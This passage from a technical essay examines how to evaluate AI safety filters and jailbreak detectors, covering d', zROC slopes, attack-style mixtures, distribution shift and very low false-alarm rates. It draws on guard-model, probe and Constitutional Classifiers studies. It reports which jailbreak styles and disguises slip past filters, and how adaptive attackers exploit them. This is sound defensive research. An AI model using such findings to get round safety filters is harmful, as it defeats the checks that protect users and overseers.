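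An evaluator who reports d_a for a filter should therefore also report √2·z(AUC) from the unbinned scores. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the fitted line does not describe the filter well and the empirical AUC is the safer summary. The evaluator should also check that the slope stays about the same when the bins change.

### Slopes of safety filters

No published study of a safety filter appears to report its zROC slope. Cacioli found that language models' scores for confidence in an answer can have unequal variances. A filter instead scores the probability that a text is unsafe, so applying Cacioli's slopes to filters is guesswork.

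Filters' published operating points give rough slopes. The two points for Iris on requests, at false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, give a slope of 1.14. The 95% interval is about 0.85 to 1.43, so equal variance remains possible.

Qwen Guard's three labels give two points on the large benchmark of 14 open filters. The filter has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 46% if "controversial" counts as unsafe, and 47% and about 7% if it counts as safe. The slope between the two points is 0.78. Sampling error is small with 79,331 texts, but two points are too few to show whether the curve bends.

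Chegini and colleagues published more detail for the safety filter they trained, giving its hit rates with written reasoning at false-alarm rates of 1%, 3% and 5% and at its default threshold. The results on OpenAI's moderation dataset were as follows.

| F | H | d' |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.0% | 1.45 |
| 3% | 40.6% | 1.64 |
| 5% | 55.0% | 1.77 |
| 24.8% (default) | 95.2% | 2.35 |

The slopes between neighbouring rows are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, so the line is nearly straight and its slope is well above 1. As the threshold rises, d' falls, which is the opposite of filter A. Someone who knew only the default result would expect the filter to catch 51% of harmful texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it caught 19%.

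Between false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, the slope lies between 1.1 and 2.1 on seven of the nine test sets. On the other two, the filter caught nothing at 1%. Not all of the lines are straight. For responses in the WildGuard test set, the slope is 2.1 between 1% and 5% but only 0.8 between 5% and 9.3%, the false-alarm rate at the default threshold, so a single d_a would describe the filter poorly.

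These slopes may be too high. Chegini and colleagues chose each threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at or below its target, and with many tied scores the actual rate could be well below 1%. Mislabelled safe texts would also steepen the line. But we would expect a steep slope if reasoning gives some safe texts very high scores, as their plots for another model suggest.

When psychologists cannot measure the slope for recognition memory, they sometimes assume it is 0.8. Levi and colleagues advise against this even for people, whose individual slopes range from 0.5 to above 1. A standard value has even less basis for filters, because the available estimates fall on both sides of 1.

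### When a filter returns only a verdict

An evaluator with only one pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot test the equal-variance assumption, because a single pair is consistent with any slope. Levi and colleagues likewise conclude that yes-or-no answers are not enough to calculate their version of d_a. The evaluator can still calculate d_a for several plausible slopes and check whether the filters' ranking stays the same.

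WildGuard and ShieldGemma both have a d' of 1.07. If both have a slope of 0.8, WildGuard has the higher d_a, at 1.09 compared with 0.92. If both have a slope of 1.2, ShieldGemma has the higher d_a, at 1.18 compared with 1.05. Without the slopes, the published rates do not show which filter separates harmful from safe content better.

Some comparisons need no assumption about the slope. On the same texts, Nemotron Safety had a higher hit rate than WildGuard (77% against 74%) and a lower false-alarm rate (31% against 33%). Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so Nemotron Safety must be at least as good at every false-alarm rate from 31% to 33%, but these results don't show which filter is better at 1%.

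Varying a chat model's system prompt can provide enough points to fit a slope, but the estimate would probably be poor. Gupta and Tanwisuth's combinations of prompt family and clarity give 24 points for each model. If s is 0.8, the average shift between answering and refusal prompts would change d' by only about 0.06, while a single d' from one answer to each of 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests has a standard error of about 0.15 at typical rates. Using the same requests with every prompt reduces the error in the differences, but a prompt can also change how well the model recognises harm, and the fitted slope would mix the two effects.

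*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* includes a check that does not depend on the normal model. It counts the requests a model refuses only with a blank image attached (a) and only without it (b), then calculates ln((a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)) separately for harmful and harmless requests. Counts of 30 and 10 give 1.07, and a positive value means the image made refusal more common. If the value were positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones, the model would be making fewer errors of both kinds with the image, whatever the variances. If it were positive for both, we could not tell from the verdicts alone whether the model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests had also changed.

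## New attack styles and changing traffic

Comparing filters by d' relies on test items that represent the traffic the filters will handle in use. The items can stop being representative when attackers find new wordings or ordinary users bring new topics and languages. Depending on which scores move, a change in traffic can leave d' unchanged, make the threshold unsuitable, or reduce the separation between the scores of harmful and harmless content.

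### Four kinds of change

The table shows how changes in traffic affect the earlier filter, which has a d' of 3.61 and a threshold of 2.33, if its operator leaves the threshold alone. Scores are in standard deviations of the safe distribution.

| Change in traffic | F | H | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 3.61 |
| Harmful items become ten times rarer | 1% | 90% | 3.61 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 61% | 3.61 |
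| Only harmful items' scores fall by 1 | 1% | 61% | 2.61 |
| Only safe items' scores rise by 1 | 9% | 90% | 2.61 |

As before, a change in the base rate affects neither H nor F. If all scores fall by 1, perhaps because users switch to a language in which the filter scores everything lower, the filter still separates the two groups equally well. At the same threshold, it misses 39% of harmful items instead of 10%, but the operator can restore the original miss rate by lowering the threshold by 1.

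If only the harmful scores fall, the hit rate drops to the same 61%. Lowering the threshold by 1 would again restore it to 90%, but F would rise to 9%. To tell these two cases apart, an operator needs the scores of recent safe items as well as the hit rate on recent attacks.

A filter with a low hit rate on a new attack style may need only a new threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports an example. At its default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught none of 60 requests in a style unlike its training data. At 0.03, it caught all 60, with no false alarms among 2,000 safe requests. The new attacks scored low, but every safe request scored lower. A d' calculated at the default threshold would not have shown this separation. With half an item added to each cell, d' is 1.1 at the default threshold and 5.9 at the lower one, though much of both values comes from the correction.

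Often the threshold and the ranking both perform worse on new traffic. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a filter that scores requests from the attention patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model. They trained it on one collection of requests and applied it to another, WildJailbreak. F1 at the original threshold fell from 0.93 to 0.56, and AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. The paper concludes that thresholds fail before rankings do, but these AUC values correspond to a d' of 3.07 and 1.47, so the ranking also lost about half of its separation.

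F1 also depends on the base rate. With both collections reweighted to be half harmful, a threshold chosen on the first collection reached an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796. The choice of threshold mattered more when the goal was few false alarms. A threshold set on the original safe requests caught only 3% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 25% for the best threshold there.

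Live traffic rarely comes with labels, so an operator may have only the filter's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample. Across four filters and five kinds of shift, it correctly signalled a change in 87% of runs. But the earlier items were safe and most of the new ones were harmful, so the alarm responded to the change in base rate as well as to new wording. Leong therefore describes it as detecting a change in scores, which is different from a loss of accuracy.

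Such an alarm can also miss a change in the harmful scores. If 1% of traffic is harmful, even a complete change in those scores moves the share of traffic below any given score by at most one percentage point, and a window of 200 scores is far too small to show that. To find out which of the four changes has happened, the operator has to label some recent safe and harmful items and measure both rates again.

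### Mixed attack styles

Harmful traffic usually contains several attack styles, or ways of wording or disguising harmful requests, and a filter may score them very differently. Suppose attackers use two styles equally often, and a filter's scores average 4 for the first style, 1 for the second and 0 for safe items, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The equal-variance model fits each style taken separately, with a d' of 4 for the first and 1 for the second.

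Together, the two styles have a mean of 2.5. Their variance is the variance within each style plus the variance between the styles:

1 + ½ × ½ × (4 − 1)² = 3.25.

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 1.8. The harmful distribution is much wider than the safe one, though neither style is on its own. d' then rises with the threshold, as it does whenever the harmful distribution is wider. The next table shows this for five mixes.

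| Share of attacks in the first style | SD of harmful scores | H at F = 1% | H at F = 0.1% | d' at F = 1% | d' at F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 95% | 82% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 87% | 74% | 3.44 | 3.73 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 52% | 42% | 2.38 | 2.88 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 18% | 10% | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 9% | 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter catches 82% of attacks in the first style and 2% in the second, so it catches 42% of an even mix. If attackers notice which style works and stop using the other, the hit rate falls to 2%, even though the filter and its false-alarm rate haven't changed.

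The index d_a corrects for unequal variance, but it still depends on how often each attack style appears in the test. It is 1.71 for the even mix and 1 for the second style alone.

Hit rates are easier than d' to adapt to a new mix of attack styles. At a fixed threshold, the overall hit rate is the average of the hit rates for each style, weighted by how common the styles are. If the rates for two styles are 82% and 2%, a mix in which the first style makes up one quarter of attacks would have a hit rate of 22%. AUC against a fixed safe set averages in the same way, but d' does not. The two styles have d' values of 4 and 1, which average 2.5, but an even mix of them has a d' of 2.38 or 2.88 at the two thresholds in the table.

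Some evidence suggests that real attack styles differ in this way. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of seven families of jailbreaks, requests that try to get around a model's safety training. The families differed in both location and spread, and some overlapped with safe requests. Because the plots show three-dimensional projections rather than filter scores, they make such mixtures plausible but don't measure them.

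### One probe at one threshold

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind published the largest error table of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They developed filters to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, in this case those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes need very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

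They trained most of the probes on 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary safe requests and only 41 multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful aim emerges over several messages. They then tested on nine sets, all of which differed in some way from the training data:

- Ordinary traffic was 33,132 short safe requests, all about coding.
- Two sets of safe lookalikes contained single requests and multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity that never became malicious.
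- The long safe requests averaged over 900,000 tokens.
- Short, multi-turn and long attacks made up three of the harmful sets.
- The other two were known jailbreaks and disguised attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written.

The table gives results for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which judged the requests by following a written instruction. "Linear" is Kramár and colleagues' "Linear Probe Rolling Exp", and "selected" is the probe they chose for further experiments. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, designed the third probe.

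| Test set | Linear | Selected | AlphaEvolve, early version | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False-alarm rate* | | | | |
| Ordinary traffic | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Short safe lookalikes | 16.8% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn safe lookalikes | 75.4% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| Long safe requests | 13.6% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| *Hit rate* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 88.6% | 91.4% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
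| Multi-turn attacks | 94.6% | 73.8% | 66.8% | 86.5% |
| Long attacks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 93.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 97.1% | 97.6% | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Attacks written by Gemini | 85.9% | 57.5% | 71.9% | 79.4% |

Kramár and colleagues chose one threshold for each probe on separate data, penalizing false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, and used it throughout. Any hit rate in a column can therefore be paired with any false-alarm rate in the same column to calculate d'. Two pairings show how much d' depends on which rates are paired.

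| Comparison | Linear | Selected | AlphaEvolve, early version | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks against ordinary traffic | 4.21 | 4.43 | 3.07 | 4.10 |
| Multi-turn attacks against multi-turn safe lookalikes | 0.92 | 1.84 | 2.57 | 1.96 |

The linear probe has a d' of 4.2 in one comparison and 0.9 in the other, with the same parameters and threshold. It ranks above the AlphaEvolve probe in the first comparison and far below it in the second. Unequal variance may contribute to the drop in d', but a filter that flags 95% of attacks and 75% of similar safe conversations separates them poorly by any index.

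For the linear probe, almost all of the drop in d' comes from changing the safe items. Replacing ordinary traffic with multi-turn lookalikes lowers d' by 3.0, while replacing the known jailbreaks with multi-turn attacks lowers it by only 0.3. For the selected probe, each replacement lowers d' by about 1.3.

The second comparison is less precise than the first. The published false-alarm rates on multi-turn lookalikes are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 such conversations and the AlphaEvolve probe flagged one of them. A 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to about 9%. Even at that rate, its d' would be about 1.8, twice the linear probe's.

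A change of format alone, such as a longer request, can defeat a filter. One probe trained without long requests caught 98% of known jailbreaks but only 12% of long attacks. After training on long requests, it caught 99% of the long attacks, at 22 times the training cost. The selected probe, which has a different design, caught 97% without such training, so the first probe's weakness came from its design as well as its training data.

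### Which safe items?

Other researchers have found the same dependence on safe items with the harmful ones held fixed. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) scored prompts by how a model's uncertainty about the next token changes as it processes them. With Llama 3.1 8B and two collections of ordinary safe prompts, the average AUC over three collections of harmful prompts was 0.941, which corresponds to a d' of 2.21. They then replaced the safe prompts with the safe prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones in style. The average AUC fell to 0.348, or a d' of −0.55, so safe prompts now tended to score higher than harmful ones. They conclude that their score is relative to a chosen set of safe prompts and does not detect malicious content as such.

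The choice of safe requests can also change which of two methods looks better. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes that read the activations of 15 chat models with those models' own refusals. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many safe requests as the model refused, and compared hit rates. When the safe requests were harmless instructions containing a violent or criminal-sounding word, one probe's hit rate was 47 percentage points higher than that of the refusals. When the safe requests were worded like jailbreaks, the same probe's hit rate was 8 points lower. Both figures are medians over the 15 models.

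The probe had learned to ignore alarming words but not jailbreak wording. At the threshold that suited the first safe set, it flagged 59% of the second, although the models refused only 4% of it. An evaluator who used only one of these safe sets would have confidently reached a conclusion that the other contradicts.

Which safe set to use depends on the purpose. Ordinary traffic shows how often a filter wrongly flags most users' requests, while lookalikes show how often it does so for people such as security researchers and novelists, whose legitimate requests resemble harmful ones. Even if such people are rare, they can account for many of the false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the linear probe's safe traffic were multi-turn conversations about security and the rest were ordinary. The overall false-alarm rate would be 0.99 × 1.01% + 0.01 × 75.4%, or 1.75%, and this 1% would produce 43% of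 the false alarms.

Developers who test a filter on their own safe lookalikes of harmful prompts may overestimate its performance. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes retraining two prompt-injection detectors with 419 extra safe prompts that contained security-related language. False alarms fell on similar curated prompts but remained a problem on 872 difficult safe prompts from outside sources. A d' based on the curated prompts would have greatly overstated the improvement for real users.

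### Harmful requests and successful ones

The value of d' also depends on what the label "harmful" means. In most benchmarks, it means that the request has a harmful aim. An operator may care more about the harmful requests that the chat model behind the filter would answer, because blocking a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents little direct harm.

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain and a disguised version, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer them. A separate filter, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each answer was harmful. Disguising the requests lowered the AUC for detecting harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803, equivalent to a fall in d' from 2.15 to 1.21. The share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 5% to 27%.

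Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed. The AUC for success was 0.220, with a 95% interval of 0.109 to 0.343.

They then set the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless requests, and it flagged 5.7%. The filter blocked 31 of the failed attacks and four of the successful ones. These counts give three different values of d'.

| Items that count as harmful | Items that count as safe | H | F | d' |
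|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests | 35% | 5.7% | 1.20 |
| The 27 successful ones | Harmless requests | 15% | 5.7% | 0.54 |
| The 27 successful ones | The 73 failed ones | 15% | 42% | −0.85 |

The first row measures how well the score detects a harmful aim. The second measures how well it distinguishes requests that would lead to harm from innocent users' requests, which is probably closest to what an operator wants. The third measures how well it predicts which attacks will succeed. The value there is negative, but blocking an attack that would have failed does not inconvenience an innocent user. The filter was still useful, since it blocked successful attacks at 2.6 times the rate of harmless requests. However, its 35% block rate on harmful requests greatly overstates the share of successful attacks it stopped.

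The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 successes, but the reversal itself has more support. A second automatic judge counted only 14 successes, and the AUC was again 0.220. On 350 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, 133 of which succeeded, the AUC was 0.359. Luo and colleagues also computed the score on three models and had each model answer the requests, which gave nine combinations. The whole 95% interval lay below 0.5 in six of them and above 0.5 in none. The other three involved Mistral, which answered 68% of the harmful requests even without a disguise.

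One likely reason for the reversal is that filters of this kind take their scores from the same model that answers or refuses the request. A disguise that keeps the model from detecting harm may therefore keep the filter from detecting it too. Mishra and colleagues found a related pattern in their 15 models. Just before the reply, harmful requests that the model went on to answer generally scored lower than those it refused (median AUC 0.90). Llama Guard 3, a separate model, had an AUC for success of 0.507 on Luo and colleagues' disguised requests, which is close to chance and shows no reversal.

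The model's internal features did contain information that predicts success. When Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same features with success as the label, its AUC for success was 0.930. This fell to 0.875 on a family of disguises not seen in training and to 0.725 on WildJailbreak. A drawback of this label is that success depends on the chat model and the judge, so an operator who replaces the chat model has to collect new labels even if the filter and the requests stay the same.

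Changing the label can also change which filter ranks first. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), ShieldGemma was the best of several existing filters at recognising harmful inputs, with an AUC of 0.965, but Granite Guardian was the best at predicting how the chat model would behave, with an AUC of 0.842. Each winner was picked after the results were known, and Llama Guard was excluded from the second comparison because it had supplied the labels. The difference may therefore be partly due to chance, but an evaluator should not assume that a ranking for one label holds for the other.

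### Familiar prompts and new ones

A benchmark may overstate separation because a filter's developers trained it on similar items. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

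These accuracies combine hits with correct rejections. For Qwen3Guard, the published totals imply a hit rate of about 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 8% on the public prompts, which gives a d' of 2.7. On the new prompts, its hit rate was between 29% and 36%. Only ten of the new prompts were safe, too few to measure a false-alarm rate. If that rate stayed at about 8%, d' fell to about 1.

Young recommends judging filters by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. A version of Granite Guardian with 5 billion parameters did best by that standard, falling only from 56.2% to 49.7%. But a filter that already separates harmful from safe prompts poorly has little accuracy to lose. This one wrongly flagged 26% of safe prompts. It correctly flagged 50% of harmful prompts, let 12.5% through, and apparently gave no usable verdict on the rest. Its small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence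 that its ability carries over to new attacks.

The size of the other losses has at least two possible explanations. Developers may have trained the filters on the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. Young's new categories placed requests in plausible professional settings, and the ten filters together gave the right verdict on only 3% of requests with a business setting. Young considers training on the public prompts a possible cause but says the test cannot prove it.

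In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) separated these explanations by keeping the test prompts the same and changing the training data. Fomin trained probes on 18 collections totaling 105,000 prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, as is usual, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one collection at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. The equivalent d' fell from 3.75 to 1.91, although the prompts were no harder.

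Several prompt collections were entirely harmful or entirely safe, so a probe could do well by recognising the collection instead of the harm. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's collection, and it was right 96.6% of the time. However, some of the measured fall may come from pooling. The AUC of 0.912 was calculated from the pooled scores of many separately trained probes. If their scales differ slightly, pooling lowers the AUC even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

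Filters with near-perfect results on familiar prompts can differ widely on new ones. On prompts like those in their training data, all the probes that Mishra and colleagues tested had an AUC of at least 0.998, and Llama Guard 3 had 1.000. They then tested reworded requests, making some harmful ones look innocent and some harmless ones look suspicious. The AUC of Latent Guard, an earlier published probe, fell to between 0.54 and 0.71, depending on the chat model, and that of Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.811. The scores of both harmful and harmless requests could change in this test, so the fall in AUC combines the effects of new attacks and new safe items.

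### Reporting results for each attack style

Evaluators can deal with part of the problem by reporting each attack style separately, using the same threshold and the same named set of safe items. All styles then share one false-alarm rate, so the hit rate H and d' rank them in the same order. For example, with ordinary traffic as the safe set, Google DeepMind's selected probe caught 98% of known jailbreaks (d' = 4.43) and 58% of the attacks written by Gemini (d' = 2.65).

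For each attack style, the hit rate H is usually more useful than d'. An operator can average the hit rates over any expected mix of styles and does not need the normal model to interpret them. A d' for each style helps mainly when the operator wants to predict performance at another threshold. The equal-variance assumption behind that prediction is more plausible for a single style than for a mixture, but it still needs checking. Publishing hit rates at two or three thresholds removes most of the need to rely on the assumption.

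Estimates from smaller groups are less certain. With 60 items and a hit rate of 50%, a 95% interval extends about 13 percentage points either way. A filter that catches all 60 items of one attack style could still miss about 5% of attacks in that style.

When an evaluator tests many attack styles, the lowest measured catch rate also tends to be below the filter's true rate for that style. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the attacks in each of ten styles, and the evaluator tests it on 50 items from each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 71% by chance alone. The evaluator should retest the lowest-scoring style on fresh items before concluding that the filter is weaker against it.

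Evaluators cannot test a filter on attack styles that nobody has invented yet, but they can imitate the situation by holding back some known styles while a developer trains the filter or sets its threshold. *Conf-Guard* (2026) describes a method that uses labelled conversations to set thresholds with a statistical guarantee about errors. When its developers set the thresholds using ten attack styles and tested them on three others, the guarantee occasionally failed, but the method often remained fairly reliable.

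Testing a filter on held-back attack styles shows how it might do on a new style that resembles the old ones. But attackers can try many styles and keep the one that works, so the filter's average result on the held-back styles may be far too optimistic. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the filter.

Operators can also watch for new attack styles after release. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes keeping the ordinary filter for individual requests and adding a second detector for changes in the stream of incoming attacks. When it signals a change, the operator can collect examples of the new style, label them and recalibrate the filter. The second detector needs a run of requests in the new style before it can signal a change, so some of the first attacks may still get through.

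## Very low false-alarm rates and rare harm

Most operators need a filter that catches harmful items at a very low false-alarm rate, but the argument for d' assumes that they need one that separates safe from harmful items well overall. Nearly all traffic is harmless, and at a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has ten of them blocked on average. Operators therefore often set the threshold so that at most one safe item in a thousand exceeds it. A filter with good overall separation can still catch few harmful items at such a threshold.

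### How Anthropic set and judged its filters

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the filters' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation of these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For a later version, limited to chemical weapons, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. For example, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The guarded model blocked 95% of test jailbreaks,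 and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The increase amounts to only 19 conversations, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of Constitutional Classifiers. It compares individual filters by setting each one to flag 0.1% of WildChat and measuring how many of about 7,000 recorded attacks still succeed. This compares misses at the same false-alarm rate, so it does not need d'. In the final system, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. Whether the system refuses then depends on both scores. In a month of production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

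Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two figures come from different samples, guarded models and constitutions. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so a closer comparison gives a drop of about a third.

| System | Production traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
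|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One filter for whole exchanges | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The last three columns come from red-teaming, in which Anthropic paid people to attack the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtains answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Counting these vulnerabilities captures a risk that a hit rate does not, because an attacker who finds one reliable method can reuse it even if the filter catches nearly every other attack.

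The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the earlier and final designs were equally vulnerable, a split at least as favourable to the final one would occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also raised the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the second and third rounds of testing.

More recent filters have triggered much more often. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its cautiously set safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions rather than queries and covers more subjects, but the gap is still large, since a rate of 0.05% per query would affect at most 1% of sessions with 20 queries each. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic. Flagged queries went to a less capable model,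 so a false alarm inconvenienced the user less than a refusal would have.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter, which reduced the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Without hit rates from before and after the update, we cannot tell how much of this reduction came from better separation of harmful and harmless queries and how much from a higher threshold for flagging. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

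### Extrapolating from 5% to 0.1%

An operator who needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may find only results reported at 5%. If harmful and safe scores have equal variance, d' can be used to estimate the detection rate at 0.1% from the 5% result, but otherwise the estimate can be much too high or much too low. For example, filter A from earlier gives harmful scores with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, while another filter, C, gives harmful scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Safe scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

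At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the two filters have almost identical d' values, 2.32 and 2.36. The table compares their true hit rates with those predicted from these d' values by assuming equal variance.

| F | Threshold | H predicted for both | True H, filter A | True H, filter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 75–76% | 75% | 76% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 50–51% | 63% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 22–23% | 48% | 1.5% |
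| 0.01% | 3.72 | 8–9% | 36% | 0.03% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the threshold by 1.45. Under the equal-variance model, z(H) falls by the same amount. It actually falls by half as much for filter A and twice as much for filter C, whose threshold ends up more than two standard deviations above the average harmful score.

The indices that allow for unequal variance, d_a and AUC, also fail to show that C catches almost nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. C scores higher than A on both, with a d_a of 2.53 against 1.90 and an AUC of 0.96 against 0.91.

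Real detectors can behave like filter C. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use a chat model's internal signals. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known benign and malicious prompts. On Llama 2, it had an AUC of 0.942 for a family of jailbreaks called SAA. If the equal-variance assumption held, a detector with this AUC would catch about 73% of SAA jailbreaks at the measured false-alarm rate of 5.4%. MTK caught 11.4% at that rate, and all of them at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%.

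On the 500 safe test prompts, those two rates amount to 27 and 38 false alarms. Most of the SAA prompts therefore scored in a narrow band just below the threshold. All of them contained the same harmful request, but this probably doesn't explain the bunching, because MTK also caught only 11.2% of 850 SAA prompts with different requests.

In Tehabsim and colleagues' results, the ranking of two detectors also reverses at a lower false-alarm rate. On Llama 3, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, MTK caught an average of 74% across twelve jailbreak families and a linear probe caught 68%. With thresholds set for 1%, MTK caught 17% and the probe 42%. MTK had the higher average AUC, 0.962 against 0.938, so an operator who chose by AUC would have picked the worse detector for the stricter setting. The exact size of the reversal is uncertain, because at the 1% setting MTK flagged only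 three of the 500 safe prompts and the probe two.

### What a flag means when harm is rare

Suppose that 100 of every million items are harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each filter flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe items. Filter A also flags 48 of the harmful items. Filter B, whose scores for harmful items have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, flags 28, and filter C flags one or two. Only 4.6% of the items A flags are harmful, and 2.7% of the items B flags.

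The general rule is

harmful flags / safe flags = (harmful items / safe items) × (H/F).

For A, H/F is 482, so there is about one harmful flag for every 21 safe ones. For half of the flags to be correct, H/F would have to be about 10,000. Even a filter that caught every harmful item would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% or less to reach that ratio. If operators raised each filter's threshold until half of its flags were correct, A would still catch 31% of harmful items, while B would catch about 1.5%.

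The proportion of correct flags on a benchmark can therefore be very misleading. If 1% of items were harmful, 83% of A's flags would be correct at the same threshold, and many benchmarks contain an even larger share of harmful items.

How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged items. If people review them, they would read about 22 items to find each harmful one with filter A, and about 37 with filter B. If the filter refuses them automatically, the operator may care more about the 1,000 safe users it turns away, which is the same for both filters.

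In a cascade, the first filter can flag far more items because a second filter checks the ones it flags. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, B catches 80% of harmful items and A catches 75%, so B would pass more of them to the second stage. The same operator could reasonably prefer B for screening and A for refusing requests without a second check.

### Measuring the low end of the curve

The simplest alternative to d' is to report the hit rate at the false-alarm rate the operator needs, or at several low rates such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

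The evaluator should also state which safe items they used to set the threshold and what false-alarm rate it produced on separate, realistic traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. MTK then flagged 12% to 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the chat model. A hit rate reported "at 5%" would therefore have come with a much higher false-alarm rate in use.

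An ROC plot with a logarithmic false-alarm axis can help when the required rate is not yet known. On an ordinary ROC plot, all false-alarm rates below 1% occupy the leftmost hundredth of the width, where the curves are hard to tell apart. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as that from 10% to 100%, so it is easy to see that A and B cross at 2.3% and that C collapses below 1%.

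Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, plot hit rate against false-alarm rate, with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic axis, and measure the area under the curve between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%. They consider ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-alarm rates and the hit rate at any single false-alarm rate too noisy. If the width of the plot is set to 1, this area is the average hit rate over logarithmically spaced false-alarm rates.

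| Measure | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AUC | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Logarithmic area, F from 0.1% to 10% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic area, F from 1% to 10% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

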